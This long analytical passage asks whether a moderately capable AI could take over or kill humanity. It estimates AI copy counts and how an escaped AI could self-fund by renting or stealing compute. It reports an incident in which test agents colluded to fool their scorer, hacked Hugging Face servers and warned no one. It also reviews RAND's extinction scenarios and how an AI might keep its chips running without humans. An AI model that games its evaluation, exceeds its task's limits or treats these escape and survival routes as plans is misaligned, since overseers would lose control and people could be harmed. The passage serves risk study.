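The estimated number of workers depends heavily on the method. If Epoch AI had assumed that a worker needs as much computing as a human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it would have estimated 100,000 workers on the same hardware instead of 7 million. Forecasters also disagreed widely in advance. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as expecting 3 million copies of GPT-5 to run in parallel, 15 times the later guess.

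Even so, Karnofsky's number now looks realistic. Li and Bye's estimate for the most capable models, converted from employees' hours back into agents running nonstop, is 33 to 167 million at once, which is within a factor of ten of his 300 million. The estimate assumes chips that factories will have made by the end of 2027, although data centres may take longer to install them. However, no single AI would have all these chips. OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half.

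### A copy is not a person

Karnofsky's comparison with the human workforce treats each copy as one worker. The book's companion site puts little weight on such comparisons because an instance probably won't be much like a person. In some ways an instance is worth more than a human worker. It can work much faster, and a company can add thousands of fully trained instances in minutes, while a human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate.

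Extra copies of a model don't help if it can't do some part of a job at all. Epoch AI noted in October 2025 that there were still many tasks that people could do and AIs could not, however much computing the AIs used. AIs have also had trouble with very long jobs, though less every year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Part of the difficulty is memory, because an instance has only what the model learned in training and whatever is in its current session. If one instance learns how a company's accounts work, the others don't know this unless it writes it down and they read it.

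Copies also have the same blind spots. Suppose each instance has a 1% chance of finding a security hole. If their chances are independent, at least one of 300 instances will find it about 95% of the time. But if the model has a gap in its knowledge that makes it overlook this kind of hole, every copy will overlook it, however many there are. Large numbers are most useful when one success is enough and the instances try different things.

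Large numbers of AI workers are less useful when tasks have to be done in order. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. Much of the work of turning research into power is sequential. Somebody has to build prototypes, run trials, get permits and set up production, and a hundred million extra researchers would mostly wait for the results. The workers would also need managing, just as a human manager given a million new staff would have to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and stop people from duplicating each other's work. AI supervisors could do some of this, and companies will have had years of practice with smaller numbers of them, but it is hard to see how a developer could put 300 million new workers to good use within a year.

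Karnofsky's conclusion may hold with fewer copies, because what they control could matter more than how many there are. Governments might treat the first human-level AI as a strategic weapon and use it for military research, surveillance or drones, at guarded sites with their own power supply. A few thousand copies there would have more opportunity to do harm than millions answering customers' emails, and the site could serve as what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", where the AIs are safe from shutdown.

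### Who pays for the copies?

Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow beyond 300 million, because the copies could earn money, rent hardware to run more copies, and find ways to use each chip more efficiently. In the scenario he thinks most likely, companies pay for this growth because running huge numbers of AIs is profitable, so the AIs don't need a business of their own. They behave well until they have a good chance of winning.

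He also considers a world where people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. Plenty of computing power that could run them would then be used for other things or sit idle. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised him on the essay, describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that broke into a few servers could make some copies of itself, recruit human helpers and start earning money. To outsiders, it might look like a small trading firm that rents a lot of servers.

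Such an AI grows only if it earns more from each hour on a chip than it pays for that hour. Suppose it rents 100 chips for $2,000 a month each and spends everything it earns on renting more.

| Earnings per chip per month | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| $1,900 | The fleet shrinks by 5% a month |
| $2,200 | The fleet grows by 10% a month and reaches 100,000 chips in six years |
| $4,000 | The fleet doubles every month and reaches 100,000 chips in ten months |

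An AI that made a 10% profit each month and spent it on more chips would double its fleet in just over seven months, about as fast as the world's AI computing capacity doubles. After six years it would have about a thousand times as many chips but roughly the same share of the total.

Large profits would be hard to keep. While human-level AI is scarce, an AI can charge nearly what a person would and pay far less for its chips. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* puts a full working day's output at about 10 million tokens, at about $1 per million, so the AI would spend about $10 a day. But anyone else with access to a similar model can do the work at the same cost, and competition will push the price down towards it. The price of chips may rise at the same time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing will make the most capable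 models more expensive to use.

An AI that has escaped with a copy of itself would also earn less for the same work over time, because its abilities would stay fixed while prices fell. If the cost of its level of performance continues to fall 13-fold a year, work that sells for $100 today will sell for about $8 next year, and its competitors will have switched to newer models by then. The escaped AI could make itself run more efficiently. It could also pay to use the newer models, but they might not share its goals.

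An AI could avoid these limits by stealing money or computing power, since it wouldn't have to undercut anyone. Frequent failures wouldn't necessarily stop it either. If setting up a secret source of income works only one time in six, ten independent attempts have about an 84% chance of at least one success. This makes a small self-funding AI quite plausible. A hidden fleet of 300 million is much less plausible, because at $10 for eight hours of work, running it around the clock would cost about $3.3 trillion a year, several times the revenue of the largest company in the world.

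Only the AI industry as a whole might be able to pay for a fleet that size. Li and Bye calculate that if AI companies' revenues continue to grow fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But selling just a fifth of the projected computing power at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Unless demand grows much faster than it has so far, there will be more agents than paid work for them. So whether AIs ever number in the hundreds of millions depends mainly on demand for their work.

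### Would they act together?

Karnofsky assumes that the copies cooperate, and says they could do so in many ways, such as by opening email accounts and writing to each other. But an AI planning a revolt also has to know who will read its messages, which is harder than sending them, because a person could open an account, pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Anything that helps AIs check one another's intentions might also help their owners check the AIs' intentions. Different companies also train their AIs for different purposes and watch them closely, so an AI at one company can't assume that an AI at another shares its goals.

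An accident in July 2026 provided real evidence. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, each meant to work alone, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that one of these agents set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. The agents with impossible tasks were all looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They got as far as running their own code on its servers.

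The agents organised themselves into a team within days, without being told to. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and those who took them on often passed parts of the work to others. The group developed rules for claiming jobs and for vetoing actions that could damage shared equipment. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

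This is strong evidence against the idea that AIs would find it too hard to cooperate. Their readiness to join in is also troubling. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. One refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. huggingface.wtf's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that three considered warning people, but that METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

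None of the 1,200 agents warned anyone. If each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of no warnings would have been about 1 in 170,000, so the true rate was probably much lower, perhaps below 1 in 400. Large numbers would strengthen an open attack, but they would make a secret one harder to hide. A conspiracy of 300 million would need a rate far below 1 in 400 to stay secret. Even if only one copy in 10 million gave it away, there would be about 30 warnings.

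The agents' common purpose was also much narrower than a takeover. OpenAI had given them all the same test, so a way to beat the scorer would have helped every one of them. Dividing up power over the world would give them much more to disagree about. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A single internal model produced nearly all the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced roughly 5%, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would work together. The investigation didn't cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

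They were not a very effective team either. They sometimes duplicated work or fell into conflict, and they had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period METR studied ended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they didn't use them because they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up. They had apparently drawn the same wrong conclusion from a paper about the test.

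By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every main coordinator of the attack that METR identified. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. Work on the attack then dropped sharply, partly because the attack had done little to help with the scorer and partly because its coordinators were no longer running.

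## Could existing weapons and known biology kill everyone?

However well a group of AIs works together, it needs some means of killing people. Without nanotechnology, it would have to use weapons that already exist or that known science could produce. Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined how far such means could go. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and Michael Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

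The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then looked for a counterexample by asking whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill every human being. They didn't consider whether an AI would want to do this, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

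One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove much less, because an AI might use some other method and the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend. Searching for scenarios is still quite a good way to assess the threat from a moderately capable AI, because many of the obstacles found this way are physical and would hinder any attacker, however clever.

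### Nuclear war

The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Vermeer's team concluded that even an AI that launched all of them would probably not cause extinction. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even with the worst choice of targets, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

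*Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post by landfish, estimates how much land nuclear explosions could flatten. A one-megaton warhead knocks down most houses within an area of 155 square kilometres, so 14,000 of them, the world's stock at the time, would flatten about 2.2 million square kilometres. The post compares this with 10.2 million square kilometres of urban land. That figure is too high because it is 2% of the Earth's whole surface, including oceans, and 2% of the land is only about 3 million square kilometres. But the post also deliberately assumes warheads about ten times as powerful as the real average. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its power, so warheads of average size would flatten roughly half a million square kilometres, which is about a sixth of the urban land and 0.3% of all land.

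Fallout travels further than the blast, but the wind spreads it unevenly, it decays to survivable levels within weeks, and a thick layer of earth protects people from it. Much of the southern hemisphere would probably get very little.

Famine would kill far more people than the weapons themselves. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, an effect called nuclear winter. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. According to CBS News, the 4,400 weapons used in the larger war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air and kill 360 million people directly, and hunger would kill the rest. Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict*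 puts the toll at 63% of the world's population and lists Australia and New Zealand among the places that would fare best. About 3 billion people would survive.

The true toll could be much lower. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) notes that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer exist, and that some assumed countries would fire their entire arsenals, though about half is more likely. But the committee did no modelling of its own, and it found large uncertainties at every step from the fires to the crop failures. Scientists are still divided (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025).

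Extinction looks unlikely even on the pessimistic models. Luke Oman, who co-wrote an earlier paper on the 150-million-tonne soot scenario, put the chance that it would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Some farming would still be possible near the equator, and people could turn to other foods. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes research into foods that could make up for a severe global shortfall, although nobody has run field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions. One reader of landfish's post, however, argued that desperate refugees might overwhelm the places where food could still grow.

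These estimates apply to the weapons that exist now. Carl Shulman noted in the same discussion that the world had over 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. He calculated that the United States and China could build arsenals of millions of warheads in about a decade if they spent as large a share of their income on weapons as countries did in the 1950s. He still put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 well below 0.1%.

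It is much easier to see how an AI might start a nuclear war than how it could kill everyone with one. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways the RAND team considered: a government might put AI into its launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI might gain control of the weapons without permission. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes another way AI could make war more likely, in which an AI arms race between two nuclear states turns military and raises the probability of a first strike. None of this requires superintelligence, and billions of people could die, but the RAND team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction this way.

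### Disease

The RAND team took disease more seriously. Past epidemics have killed many people but have not come close to killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5% of the world's population, and that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Such a pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached.

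Engineering might overcome the limit on how deadly a disease can be. Vermeer's team thought that someone could probably design a disease that kills nearly everyone it infects, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle they saw was that some communities would isolate themselves once the disease obviously threatened the whole species, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

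Specialists disagree about how likely an engineered disease is to be the main cause of human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the chance "extremely low", though not zero. The philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. Some people who work on biosecurity are more skeptical than Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They doubt that a disease could kill everyone while people were trying to stop it, and they doubt even more that an AI near the human level could find such a disease. Vermeer describes his team as a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, so its opinion about what biological design can achieve should probably count for less than that of people who work on biosecurity.

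A disease could more plausibly kill a large part of humanity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that, without very substantial preparations such as stockpiles of protective suits, a single release of a pathogen could kill most people on Earth. Such a release would still leave a great many people alive.

### Heating the planet

In the third case, the RAND team's most surprising result was that a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases, less than the world's yearly plastic production, would leave nowhere for humans to live. Industry can already make these gases, which are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because carbon dioxide is too weak to make the whole planet uninhabitable and people would move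 to wherever they could still live, including the poles.

In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the report calls this "a true extinction threat" and says it could falsify the team's own hypothesis. Living on a remote island can protect people from war or disease but not from changes to the air, so no one would have to track down survivors.

However, the same report says it is unclear how AI would help. Making 300 megatons of gas over ten years would require a large new branch of the chemical industry, producing 30 megatons a year. The AI would have to hide its purpose from the people who built and ran the plants, and hide the gas from international monitoring. If people discovered the plan halfway through, they could close the plants. The physics is more convincing here than in the other two cases, but an AI would have to keep its secret for far longer.

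### Most people and all people

The difference between killing most people and killing everyone is easy to underestimate because the percentages look similar. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63% | 3 billion | The worst nuclear winter in Xia and colleagues' study |
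| 90% | 820 million | The epidemics in the Americas, repeated worldwide |
| 99% | 82 million | A disease that kills everyone it infects but misses one person in a hundred |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | A disease that infects everyone and spares one in 10,000 |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | Roughly the number that could revive the species |

To leave only 5,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill all but one in 1.6 million people. How far a disease spreads matters at least as much as how deadly it is. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed 1% of people would leave a hundred times as many survivors as one that infected everyone and spared one in 10,000.

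Humanity's chance of recovering would depend on whether the survivors were together as well as on how many there were. If one person in 10,000 were immune, a town of 50,000 would have five survivors, who might not find each other or know how to grow food. An isolated community of 5,000 that the disease never reached would have a much better chance, because its families, tools and skills would be intact.

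The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill. An attack would first reach people who live close together and travel a lot. Those left would be on islands, in shelters or in remote settlements, or have some natural resistance, and by then they would know they were in danger. Finding them would take a long campaign, which the attacker would have to run after wrecking much of the transport, fuel supply and industry it needed.

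Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a prediction of extinction needs its own support. Evidence that AI could cause a war, a financial collapse or even an unprecedented global disaster supports only the early steps of the case for extinction. Someone who predicts extinction also has to explain why nobody would manage to intervene, adapt or survive.

An attacker might try several methods at once. The RAND team pointed out that a disease wouldn't need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres. Shulman thought that nuclear weapons could contribute to extinction in an all-out war that also involved biological weapons and AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that disease combined with other factors may be the most plausible scenario.

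Combining two methods would usually leave more survivors than you would get by multiplying their survival rates, because the same people may escape both. Nuclear war and disease, for example, both do most damage in crowded, well-connected places and tend to miss the same remote ones. Suppose each would kill 99% of people on its own. If they struck independently, 820,000 people would survive both. If exactly the same people escaped both, 82 million would survive. So a second weapon adds most when it reaches people the first one missed.

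### Which of the four abilities could a moderately capable AI have?

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would need extinction as an objective and control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human maintainers.

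An AI wouldn't need great ability to have the goal of killing everyone, because someone could give it that goal deliberately. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members, though it managed only local attacks. But an AI that saw people merely as an obstacle to some other goal would have less reason to kill them all. It would need to remove only the people who could interfere with it, and a fishing village without electricity couldn't do that for a very long time. The RAND team thought none of its three scenarios could end in extinction unless someone intended it.

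Control of physical systems is partly within an AI's reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running their own code on its servers within days. But launching missiles would be much harder than breaking into a company's computers, and somebody still has to do the physical work in a laboratory or factory. In the disease scenario, the RAND team thought an AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots.

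An AI may need only human helpers to cause mass death. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on these risks, quotes the RAND report as saying that "a variety of human actors" could plausibly carry out an attack with a new disease in future. If ordinary groups of people could do it, an AI about as able as they are could presumably do it by hiring or deceiving people, without any robots. This is a good reason to think that limiting AI to moderate ability would not rule out mass death.

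Persuasion also seems possible, since people of ordinary intelligence talk each other into terrible things. Concealment is harder, though how much harder depends on the plan. An AI preparing a disease would have to hide until the release, while one making greenhouse gases might have to deceive thousands of workers for years. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some recent incidents already resemble the behaviour people fear.

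Of all abilities, a moderately capable AI is most likely to lack the ability to survive without maintainers. The RAND team expected that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then stop working at the point when it had to start searching for survivors.

This weakens Turchin's point that an AI needs no robots if it is willing to die along with humanity. That is true only if its first attack kills everyone or sets off something that will. Greenhouse gases could do this, because they would keep heating the planet after the last computer failed. But the AI would have to produce them while many people were still alive to stop it. An AI that used war or disease would probably leave survivors if it stopped running when the power grid failed.

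### What if the AI takes control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks the RAND team got the order wrong, because an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population. An AI could take power in a similar way, by showing its strength and disabling enough of the opposition, perhaps with help from propaganda and hired people. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

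An AI that had already taken control wouldn't need a weapon that kills 99.99994% of people, since it could kill them in stages. It also wouldn't have to hide if nobody could resist, and it could keep people alive to maintain the power stations until it had machines to replace them. In the discussion below the article, the Observatory's side said "there's no hurry", because an AI that had taken control would probably keep it and could have billions of years to act.

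One commenter objected that this changed the question, since the RAND team had deliberately studied methods of extinction, and loss of control doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The Observatory's side answered that control makes killing easier, because whoever rules a population can order some of its members to kill the rest, and past genocides needed little technology.

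The Observatory is right about the logic, but the Dutch example supports its case less than it seems to. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that could occupy it, and an AI without soldiers or robots could not occupy a country. The Dutch could also expect most of their people to survive an occupation, whereas people who thought surrender meant eventual extinction would have much more reason to keep fighting. German rule ended after five years because powerful countries outside the Netherlands were still at war with Germany. An AI would be free of such enemies only after it had conquered the whole world.

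So the hard part becomes gaining and keeping power rather than killing everyone. That might be easier, but the RAND team's calculations can't show whether an AI could do it. The Observatory also objects that the RAND team was trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves. That objection is weak here, because a moderately capable AI would mostly think of plans that people could think of too.

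### Could a collapse be existential if people survive?

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, but public debate often conflates it with the others. Axios notes that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The RAND study addresses only the extinction part of that estimate.

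A collapse is existential if it is irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki define an irreversible collapse as one in which humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future, even if people remain alive. That civilisation wouldn't have to resemble the present one. By this definition, a war that killed 5 billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt over the next thousand years.

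It is uncertain whether survivors of a nuclear war would recover industrial technology. One commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* said that losing it permanently would arguably be an existential catastrophe in itself, and would leave people unable to deflect an asteroid. landfish expected survivors to keep the most important basic technologies and regain the rest relatively quickly. The commenter also thought that humanity could recover from most collapses, but was much less confident of this than of the claim that nuclear war wouldn't kill everyone directly.

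The RAND team worried that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, but our ancestors' long survival is somewhat reassuring. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the human genus has survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending it each year. At that rate, survivors would have at most about a 1.1% chance of dying out from natural causes over 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. The comparison isn't exact, because survivors might inherit a damaged climate, and modern people depend on systems their ancestors never had.

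An AI that had caused a disaster and was still running would make recovery much less likely. After an ordinary war or plague, nobody would be trying to stop the survivors from rebuilding. The AI might destroy every new power station or government that could threaten it, while ignoring people who stayed poor and scattered. It could make the loss permanent without finding every survivor, but it would have to keep its own machines working for as long as people might rebuild.

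## Could an AI outlive the people who keep it running?

An AI runs on machines that people power, repair and replace, and this is the main obstacle to extinction by a moderately capable AI. The RAND team made operating without human maintainers one of its four requirements. Yudkowsky raised a similar requirement in an online discussion of his nanotechnology scenario, after a reader suggested that he talk about engineered pandemics instead, since ten a month would make the point without exotic materials. He replied that pandemics couldn't replace nanotechnology in his argument, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill "the humans currently keeping its computers turned on". He proposed instead that the AI take over something that already copies itself, such as algae, and use it to build enough computing hardware to keep running after everyone is dead.

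Another reader proposed that an AI could use pandemics to kill people and ordinary robots to keep itself running, with a moderate increase in the intelligence controlling the robots. Yudkowsky said this was false. He wrote that one well-directed algae cell could rebuild a collapsed world economy, but existing robots under "moderate intelligence" could not.

The reader replied that an AI wouldn't need most of the world economy, which exists to feed, house, transport and entertain people. It would only have to keep its first computers running until its machines could make more machines, and could stay mostly switched off in the meantime. The reader admitted not knowing how fast the hardware wears out or how hard power stations are to run. Yudkowsky then said he did expect a superintelligence to manage the recovery with existing robots. The reader took this as agreement and guessed that something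 like "GPT-7", with current robotics projects, might be enough.

Both thought today's machinery might be sufficient under a good enough controller, but they still disagreed about how good the controller had to be. The answer determines whether a moderately capable AI could succeed, and on Yudkowsky's view it would fail. This puts Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the nanotechnology scenario, on the sceptics' side here.

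### Killing everyone as suicide

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, from the research project AI Impacts, gives the objection in its bluntest form. ("TAI" is transformative AI.) It argues that if everybody on Earth fell over dead within the same second, as in the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, the AI would lose too. People operate the power stations and make replacements for the countless parts of the grid that can break. The AI's chips (GPUs) last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered across the world. Much of those companies' knowledge is in their engineers' heads. New engineers learn it by working beside experienced ones, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

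AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work all this out for itself, but thinks it couldn't be confident without trying, and would otherwise be risking its whole future on untested skills. Better robots wouldn't remove the problem, since most people already have hands capable of skilled manual work and still need years to learn a trade.

The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also try to force or persuade the existing experts to work for it. AI Impacts thinks it would need all the relevant experts, who are spread over many countries, and that this is harder than winning over a small group it chose.

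People could watch an AI practise without objecting, which weakens the point about visible practice. Companies would like AIs to run factories and power stations, so an AI could learn these skills openly and at its owners' expense. AI Impacts imagines people asking an AI to show that it can rebuild itself from scratch. That request would be obviously dangerous, but automating one more job in a chip factory wouldn't seem dangerous.

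One reader complained that AI Impacts had listed the AI's problems without trying to solve them, and so had missed obvious partial solutions, such as stockpiling spare parts or moving to a data centre with its own power supply. When it attacks, the AI also only needs to be confident that it will have a chip factory before too many of its chips fail, which is easier than having one already but still hard.

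### What self-sufficiency requires

Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their physical infrastructure, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

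Whether an AI meets Cotra's test of self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is. Suppose an AI could run power stations through robots, but people still run them. If those people died, the electricity might fail before the AI could build the robots, so Cotra wouldn't count the AI as self-sufficient. She allows that it might find a creative way out.

The tasks below are the ones she lists. The timings are rough and aren't hers.

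| Task | What it involves | When it becomes urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the power on | Robots that run and repair power stations, lines and cooling | Days to weeks |
| Repairing everything else | Spare parts, buildings, more robots | Months to years |
| Making new chips | Mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits into them | Before too many old chips fail |
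| Making more copies | More efficient software at first, then new data centres and power sources | After the software gains run out |
| Lasting for centuries | Replacing scarce materials, coping with heat and pollution from its own industry, surviving solar storms that damage power grids | Decades onwards |

Cotra thinks AIs clearly lack these abilities today, but that a self-sufficient AI population will more likely than not exist within ten years. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), she guessed that sustaining the current AIs takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has mapped out the work in enough detail to count them.

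Her definition is deliberately demanding, and an AI could outlive humanity without meeting it on the day of the attack. A population of AIs that can't yet make chips, but will learn how in time, isn't self-sufficient by her definition but would still survive. An AI that could never replace its chips would eventually stop running, but even twenty years might be long enough to hunt down the last people. An AI therefore has to be able to become self-sufficient eventually if it is to survive long-term, but not if its only goal is to kill everyone, which requires it to last only as long as the search.

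### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an AI could get people to release new pandemics and needn't worry if the grid then failed. In his view, it could rebuild from a single chip connected to a solar panel, as long as it also had a remotely controlled robot that could build more robots and scavenge more chips and panels. In the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a critic replied that robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The critic also argued that AIs that hadn't automated the economy beforehand would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to restart robot production, because they would have very little computing power and fewer easily accessible resources.

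Byrnes then considered the simplest case, in which everyone on Earth drops dead at once, leaving an AI as able as the great mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two robots. The robots can find more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots out of scrap. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. There are usable GPUs in ordinary houses and, Byrnes thought, hundreds of millions more in data centres. If one robot broke, the other could repair it. Students have built crude fingerless robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

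One critic argued that without people to maintain them, the power generators would break and the grid would collapse within days. The critic said the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most, so it couldn't carry out its other projects.

But the solar panel was in the story so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Byrnes conceded that home solar systems are often wired to shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panel. The critic had not realised that the AI was running only on off-grid solar power. Given that assumption, the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, "albeit painfully and slowly", and that a misaligned AI of this kind was therefore an existential threat.

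This concession means that an AI would not necessarily shut down when the grid fails. The grid might also last longer than the critic thought, because hydroelectric dams can run for some time unattended and demand for electricity would fall as people died. Suppose a coal-fired station has 60 days of fuel at full output. An AI that cut off every other customer and needed only a tenth of that output could run for more than a year on that fuel, if nothing broke. It would have to cut demand carefully, though, since a sudden drop can itself bring down a grid.

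Byrnes's example is much more favourable to the AI than the present situation, because it assumes that one chip can run a human-level mind. The largest current models are too big for a single chip and run on linked chips in data centres, so a home graphics card would be of little use. If it took thousands of good chips to control one robot in real time, the AI might never control enough robots to build more chips. But self-driving cars already manage with the chips they carry, and controlling a robot may not take much more computing. Byrnes also expects future AIs to need far less computing than today's.

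Supplying electricity is a smaller problem, but it still takes work. A modern data-centre chip draws about 700 watts. A 400-watt rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip needs about ten panels and a set of batteries. For 10,000 chips, the robots would have to collect and wire up about 100,000 panels.

The robots are the least convincing part of the story. Those student-built machines had human operators and did chores in kitchens that people kept supplied. Building a second robot from car parts is much harder than making coffee, and each generation built from scrap may be clumsier than the last. With only two robots, one bad fall could end the project. A thousand robots would be much safer, since some could fail while others learned, and a large factory might already have that many.

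The AI must also learn as it goes. Byrnes was writing about a future kind of AI that learns continuously, as people do. Cotra notes that current agents are worse than people at learning on the job and at long-term memory, which would matter a lot to a lone AI trying to master hundreds of trades that nobody had fully written down. It would have to rely on notes or retrain itself with whatever computing power it had left.

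### How long would the chips last?

An AI that rebuilds slowly might never finish, because its stock of chips shrinks in the meantime. If chips fail at a rate that doesn't change with age, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−t/L), where L is the mean life. With a mean life of 6 years, in the middle of AI Impacts' range, about 19% of chips would survive for 10 years and fewer than 1% for 30. With a mean life of 20 years, about 61% would survive for 10 years and about 22% for 30.

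The time before the AI runs short of chips matters most to it. That time is L × ln(N₀/N), where N₀ is the number of chips it starts with and N is the number it needs. Suppose it starts with 10 million.

| | Mean life 6 years | Mean life 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still working after 10 years | 1.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Still working after 30 years | 67,000 | 2.2 million |
| Time until 1 million are left | 14 years | 46 years |
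| Time until 10,000 are left | 41 years | 138 years |
| Time until one is left | 97 years | 322 years |

The time available grows only with the logarithm of the initial stock, so collecting more chips helps little. Doubling the stock to 20 million would give the AI only about 4 more years if chips last 6 years on average, or about 14 more if they last 20. Making the chips last twice as long would double the time available. The AI should therefore put more effort into cooling and spare parts than into scavenging.

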